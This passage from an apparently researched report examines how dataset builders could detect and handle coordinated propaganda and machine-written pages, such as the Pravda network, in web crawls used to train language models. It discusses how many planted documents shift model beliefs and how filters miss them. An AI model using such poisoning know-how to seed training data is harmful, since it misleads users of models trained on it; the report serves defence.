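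The researchers also grouped sites that ran on exactly the same set of software, which produced 270 groups that included 1,094 machine-written sites. Shared software alone is weak evidence of a common owner, since unrelated people often choose the same popular tools. Only 36 of the groups also shared an account, an e-mail address or a custom footer. The method can also split real networks, as 14 of the 18 sites under the single AdSense account used six different sets of software between them.

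The evidence was much stronger for one group of 32 machine-written sites, which looked alike and contained the same three unusual codes for fetching data, confirming that they ran the same source code. None showed adverts or affiliate links, so the motive for making any one of them was unclear. Comparing them suggested a motive, because all 32 linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to improve their search rankings.

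The clearest clusters on the web belonged to businesses selling adverts or links, which fits the financial motive of most machine-written sites. Someone looking for propaganda would have to examine what the pages in each cluster claim, and would usually find ordinary content such as recipes.

### Google's clusters of video accounts

Google uses a similar combination of evidence on an online video platform. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, describes a system that first looks for groups of accounts that one person or script probably controls. It uses private signals such as the timing of activity, how accounts use Google's programming tools, and metadata from generative AI. It then checks whether the accounts in a group publish similar synthetic material. A language model reads a summary of each channel's content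 and upload speed and decides whether the channel breaks the rules. People review uncertain cases.

| Type of video | Automatic decision | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Violates | 95% | 83% |
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Approved | 93% | 95% |
| Generated sexual content | Violates | 95% | 68% |
| Generated sexual content | Approved | 88% | 95% |
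| Generated shock and gore | Approved | 72% | 95% |

The decisions against channels are quite precise, but more than a quarter of the automatic approvals of shock and gore were wrong. All these figures describe judgements of content. Mathur and colleagues don't report how many clusters the system found or how often the accounts in a cluster had the same operator, and the second result matters most for detecting coordination. They report that fewer than 1% of decisions were overturned, but this would miss any wrongly removed account whose owner never complained.

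Grouping accounts before judging their content would make sense for websites too, because it takes less work than examining every item separately and protects people who use AI tools on their own. However, a crawler has less data to work with than a video platform. The platform can see every upload as it happens, and often the devices and internet addresses behind it, while a crawler collects only finished pages, which may come from many hosting companies. Google also runs AdSense and Analytics, so it could probably connect far more websites than any outside researcher, but the paper doesn't describe such a system.

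### Links as a sign of trust

Hyperlinks are the web's nearest equivalent to citations, and Common Crawl lets researchers map them. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) built monthly maps of 45 to 50 million domains with over a billion links between them. They tested whether the maps could predict the credibility scores, from 0 to 1, that experts had given news sites.

| Information used | Average error |
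|---|---|
| None (the average rating for every site) | 0.167 |
| Links alone | 0.128 |
| Text alone | 0.118 |
| Links and text | 0.111 |
| Links and text over several months | 0.107 |

Links contain information, but they add only a little to what the text already shows. They would probably help less with a new campaign, because many new sites would start with fewer than three links, and Kondrup and colleagues removed such domains. The worst errors from links alone were also larger than those from text alone. Links change fast too, with only 19% of those from a three-month period present in all three months. A low credibility rating also doesn't show that a site belongs to a network.

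Using links as a sign of trust assumes that people check what they link to. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, tested this assumption for the Pravda network. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) identified 919 outside sites that had linked to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025. Analysts then read one linking page from each of the 303 English-language sites.

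| How the page treated the Pravda article | Share |
|---|---|
| As a credible source | 81% |
| As Russian, but without further warning | 11% |
| As part of a Russia-aligned operation | 3% |
| Link only in a comment section or similar | 5% |

The 81% figure covers only sites that had already linked to Pravda. It includes any page that used an article without disclosing its origin, whether or not the claim was true. About three quarters of the pages came from sites that mainly publish commentary, but 34 sites with more than a million visits a month, including The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes, also treated the articles as reliable.

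Wikipedia's editors often made the same mistake. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A program that scored websites by the reputation of the sites linking to them would therefore have given Pravda credit for links from several of the most respected sites on the web. Warnings might not have helped, because ISD points out that search engines treat a link as a sign of trust even when the page around it refutes the linked article.

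## What a filter can do with these signals

A dataset builder with style scores, template matches and ownership clusters still has to decide which pages to act on and how. That decision depends largely on how rare coordinated pages are.

### When one page in 100,000 is planted

Suppose one page in 100,000 belongs to a coordinated corpus, so that ten million pages include 100 planted ones. Pravda's English pages would be about twice as common as that if a single Common Crawl snapshot held all 40,000 that DFRLab found. A test with 87% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the rates that Scancar and colleagues' classifier reached in its better trial, would flag 87 of the planted pages and about 100,000 of the others.

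87 ÷ (87 + 99,999) ≈ 0.0009, or 0.09%

Only about one flag in 1,150 would be right.

A perfect detector of machine-written text would do worse. If 24% of pages contain some machine writing, as Visokay and colleagues estimate, it would flag 2.4 million of the 10 million pages. Even if a language model had written all 100 planted pages, only one flagged page in 24,000 would be planted. Better detection can't fix this, because legitimate sites, such as those of plumbers and clinics, also contain machine-written text.

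If a filter flags only pages that fail more than one test, it will wrongly flag far fewer honest pages, provided the tests' errors are independent. Errors are independent when an honest page that fails one test is no more likely than any other honest page to fail another.

| What a page must fail | Planted pages flagged | Honest pages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect machine-writing detector | 100 | 2.4 million | 0.004% |
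| One 87%/99% test | 87 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| That test and the perfect detector | 87 | 24,000 | 0.4% |
| Two 87%/99% tests, independent errors | 76 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Three 87%/99% tests, independent errors | 66 | 10 | 87% |
| Two 87%/99% tests that share a fifth of their false alarms | 76 | 20,000 | 0.4% |

The last row is closer to what a builder should expect. Visokay and colleagues had two versions of the Pangram detector, but decided that their errors were too closely correlated to count them as separate readings. He and Govindan found that error rates fell steeply as they read more pages from a site, then levelled off after about five pages. The rates would have kept falling if the errors on different pages were independent, but a site that hosts the Bible has memorised text on every page, so reading more of it doesn't help.

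Signals of different kinds can also share a cause. When many sites run the same news agency story, their wording and meaning are similar and they publish in a burst. Language models reuse templates even in honest text, so a template search and a machine-writing detector will often flag the same honest text. Shared wording and shared advertising accounts make a better pair because they come from different records, though a web design firm that puts its own account number and stock text on clients' sites would trigger both.

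A builder can also improve precision by searching where planted pages are more common. If 1% of the pages about one provincial election belong to a campaign, the single test in the table has a precision of 47% on those pages, but it is hard to know which election to check.

### Whether filtering changes what a model says

Good evidence shows that removing text before training can keep a model from learning what the text contains. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could be relevant to weapons. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stronger filter dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder one sent the flagged midtraining documents to a classifier and kept those it cleared. Because most documents never reached the classifier, this filtering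 used less than 1% as much computing as training.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. When the researchers scored possible answers without showing the models the list of choices, the filtered models did no better than chance on the target subject. They showed no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training, on about 300 million tokens, meant to teach them the missing material.

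Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they dropped whole documents, the largest model was about as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. When they removed only the medical tokens from each document, that fraction fell to 1/7,000. Both methods worked better on larger models. But filtering became much less effective when the researchers randomly flipped even a small share of the classifier's labels.

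These experiments filtered out whole subjects, which have their own vocabulary. Filtering out a campaign is harder, because the filter has to remove the planted pages about a war and keep the genuine ones. Removing every page about the war would create a data void, and a chatbot would then depend on whatever it found by searching. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering only keeps planted text from influencing a model through training.

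O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, and less well against general tendencies such as toxicity. On that view, filtering would do more to keep a model from learning an invented number of arrests than from picking up a political slant. But filtering may sometimes change general tendencies too, since Tice and colleagues improved a model's choices by removing most discussion of AI from its training data.

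A filter's misses matter as well as its false alarms. If 10,000 of a campaign's documents reach a filter that catches 87% of them, 1,300 get through. That is below the roughly 2,000 at which false beliefs began to emerge in Slocum and colleagues' finetuning experiments. A campaign ten times as large would still get 13,000 through. If a campaign's effect depends on the number of documents, an imperfect filter could stop a small campaign but barely hinder a large one.

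### What to do with a flagged page

A filter can respond to flagged pages in milder ways than removing them, although most discussion of filtering assumes removal. Some of these milder responses make low precision much less of a problem.

| Response | Effect on a real campaign | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the page | Removes only pages the test caught | One honest page |
| Drop the site | Also removes pages the test missed | Everything an honest site has published |
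| Cap each source's share | Limits one large site, but not a hidden network | A large honest site loses whatever exceeds the cap |
| Keep one copy per cluster | Leaves the claim in, but only once | Honest reprints go, but one copy stays |
| Label the source | Leaves all the text in | Almost nothing, if the label does no harm |
| Send it to a person | Depends on the reviewer | The reviewer's time |

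A builder loses little by dropping pages. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a pipeline that drops a document if any one of its scores for writing, coherence, completeness or safety is low, rather than requiring several tests to agree. This cut the dataset from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. A builder who already discards a third of the remaining pages for such reasons can probably lose another 1% without much harm.

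Filtering may become less useful as computing gets cheaper. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on 670 million tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of the same text. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little computing, but it beat all five filtered versions when the models were large enough and trained for long enough. Large models also benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order. The researchers project that training on all of Common Crawl would overtake training on one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs.

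That result is a weaker argument against screening for campaigns. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the false claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough documents contain it. They argue that such text is rare in Common Crawl, but they base this on a brief check of subjects such as astronomy and world religions. Their data also predates 2023, and there was little machine-written text before then.

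Removing part of a page loses less good text than removing all of it. *FLUX* reports losing 44.8% of tokens when rejecting whole documents, and recovering much of the good text by cleaning line by line. A filter could likewise remove a planted comment and keep the legitimate article above it. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping out comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing snapshots to find new comments, but they did not test these measures. Stricter default settings in WordPress could also help, since it runs about 85% of the pages with comments in their sample.

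*Dropping a site* removes every page on it, so one wrong flag can discard many good pages. The method from He and Govindan wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites, but at that rate a filter would drop 1,200 out of a million honest sites. This would be especially unfair to a site whose only fault was a poorly moderated comment section.

*Capping a source* makes sense if the effect of planted text depends on its share of the data, as the *Hubble* experiments suggest for memorisation. But a cap by domain would do little against Pravda's 150 sites unless the builder first grouped them by owner. *Keeping one copy per cluster* would also miss reworded articles unless the program compares meaning. Its mistakes do little harm, but FineWeb's developers found that deduplicating too widely made their data worse.

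*Labelling the source* is the most interesting alternative because the builder doesn't have to throw anything away. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched one trained on 50% more data. Scrambled domain names also worked, which suggests that the label helps mainly by grouping documents from the same source. The labels also gave users some control over the model. It scored 7.3 points higher on a test of common sense when the address of a trivia site came before the prompt than when the address was that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts.

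Labels can describe quality instead of origin. Cui, Lu and colleagues (*Introspective X Training*, 2026) had a language model grade documents on accuracy and other qualities, then trained on the text with some of those grades placed in front of it. A 7.5-billion-parameter model's average test score rose from 43.1 to 48.7.

These experiments measured general ability, so they don't show whether a label protects a model from planted claims. Slocum and colleagues found that a notice saying a document was false did little to weaken the belief the document planted. A consistent source label may work differently. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) reports that models absorbed new statements more readily when they carried a tag that had proved reliable earlier in training. A new propaganda site has no such record, but a builder could give all the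 sites in one ownership cluster the same label so the model could learn about them together. Labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels on artificial languages did worse when the prompt was short.

*Sending flags to a person* is impossible page by page. With the 87%/99% test, one snapshot of two billion pages would produce 20 million flags, which would take one person roughly 180 years of full-time work to review at a minute each. Reviewing clusters is far more realistic. He and Govindan's search for sites with identical software produced only 270 groups, and one decision can cover every site in a group.

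### The objection that screening is political

Someone has to decide which campaigns a filter should look for. TildeOpen's developers removed sites that the EU had sanctioned, and developers elsewhere could use their own governments' lists. Investigators in democracies also tend to expose campaigns by rival states. A filter trained on those cases would remove Russian propaganda but leave similar work by friendly governments, which would slant the model in those governments' favor.

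Filters can also harm groups without anyone intending it. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, cites earlier work in which filters disproportionately excluded text associated with minority identities.

A filter can act on repetition and on sources that are falsely presented as independent without considering viewpoint. If one operator writes 200 sites and presents them as separate local newspapers, a builder can count them as one source whichever side they take. Zhang and colleagues conclude that builders need checks on either the correctness of content or the provenance of sources. Checking provenance requires only evidence about who published a page, while checking correctness requires someone to rule on the facts.

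This reply answers much of the objection, but a neutral rule can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. The Telegram detector that Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested took no account of politics, yet it wrongly flagged channels on "alternative geopolitics" far more often than Palestinian and Arab ones. A builder who claims neutrality should therefore measure false alarms separately for different political groups and languages. People still choose which subjects to search and which clusters to review.

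### Hard cases for the rule

The rule's effect on state media depends on how the text is published. When many Chinese newspapers print the same government script as their own reporting, they falsely appear to be independent sources, so the rule would keep only one copy. RT publishes openly under its own name, so the rule would leave it in and remove only duplicates, such as extra copies of its article on "biolabs". Anyone who wants RT out of training data altogether needs a different reason, for example that it often publishes falsehoods, and has to defend that judgement. The rule would also keep only one copy of an honest news agency report, which is consistent and fairly harmless. The rule can't restore articles that a censor has removed.

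A campaign group that publishes 500 signed articles on its own site isn't pretending to be anyone else, so the rule should leave the articles alone, however one-sided they are. Supporters who post the group's model letter on 300 sites under their own names are a harder case. They are independent people posting the same text, so keeping one copy seems fair. If each supporter asks a chatbot to reword the letter, the result may look exactly like a coordinated corpus with invented authors. A filter that examined only the text could not tell the two apart, and dropping the pages would remove real people's views from the training data.

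Grokipedia is difficult for almost the opposite reason, because it openly has one source. Elon Musk's xAI launched it in October 2025, and xAI's model Grok writes and revises the articles. *What did Elon change?* (2025) counted 885,279 articles at launch. By August 2026 there were six million, none of which had changed since 24 April, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*. Readers can suggest corrections, but DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that the system for reviewing them had stopped.

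Grokipedia's articles do differ politically from Wikipedia's. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians in the two encyclopedias. A classifier rated nine in ten of Grokipedia's Republican biographies as more conservative in tone than Wikipedia's, but only about half of its Democratic ones. Among politicians with voting records in Congress, tone followed the politician's own ideology about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. They conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates the differences between politicians rather than simply favouring one party. Their classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing a politician's views, so some of the difference may not be bias.

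Excluding Grokipedia for its slant would mean judging its viewpoint, which the rule is supposed to avoid. It would also treat Wikipedia as the neutral standard, although *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes earlier research in which both encyclopedias mostly used left-leaning framings. Source quality seems a safer reason to exclude it. *What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia relies more on unreliable sources than Wikipedia does, but some of the reliability ratings came from Wikipedia's own editors.

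Grokipedia's overlap with Wikipedia is a better reason to limit its weight. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) notes that earlier versions included articles copied or adapted from Wikipedia, and *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found that the two tell largely the same stories about the same people, with more moralised language in Grokipedia. When the two agree, it is often because one account appears twice. Koch and Posztos report that AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its claims may also reach other pages without its name. On Lawfare, DiResta asked whether it is entering training data. A cap and a source label would address both its size and its overlap with Wikipedia without requiring anyone to judge its politics.

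The rule works worst in small languages whose web pages are mostly machine-translated. Machine writing is not a warning sign there, and repetition is a poor one, because most pages are versions of something published elsewhere. If a builder treated translations as copies of the English originals, hardly any text would remain. Yet Graf and colleagues warn that a campaign could more easily saturate such a language, and Pravda already publishes in Welsh and Basque. False alarms therefore do the most harm in the same languages where a campaign might do the most damage. A builder should at least compare pages only within the language and label translations instead of dropping them. Speakers of the language could also review the largest sites, which may be few enough to make that practical.

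### Who could run the screening

Coordination is easiest to detect in crawl archives, because they hold the original pages, with links and account numbers intact, and many snapshots of the same sites. DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl to keep harmful material out of the next generation of models. An archive could publish cluster labels without deleting anything, and each dataset maker could decide how to use them. Labeling pages once, at the archive, would help small developers most, but it would also give governments and companies a single place to apply pressure.

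Dataset makers already compare documents during deduplication, so they could release the size and membership of each cluster with little extra work. Large AI laboratories have the most money and can test how removing a cluster changes a model, but they are also the hardest to check. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers said they filtered pretraining data for harmful content, but none had detailed precisely what they removed or how they judged success.

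These organisations would do better if they shared indicators such as domain names, account numbers and fingerprints of repeated text. The Pravda Dashboard, which CheckFirst maintains with help from DFRLab, shows the value of a shared record, because DFRLab used it to find the network's pages in Common Crawl. A list that affects training data would need more than names:

- the evidence for each entry, with archived copies, because operators can change or delete their pages
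- dates, because an honest buyer may later take over an abandoned domain
- a degree of confidence, so that a weak match leads to a label and only a strong one to removal
- a way for site owners to appeal

The hardest choice is how much to publish. Publishing the full list lets outsiders check it for political bias, but it also shows operators which accounts and domains to abandon. Scancar and colleagues faced the same choice and kept their classifier private. A compromise would be to publish clusters after a delay and let independent auditors examine the current list, but a campaign that changes domains every few months would still be hard to track.
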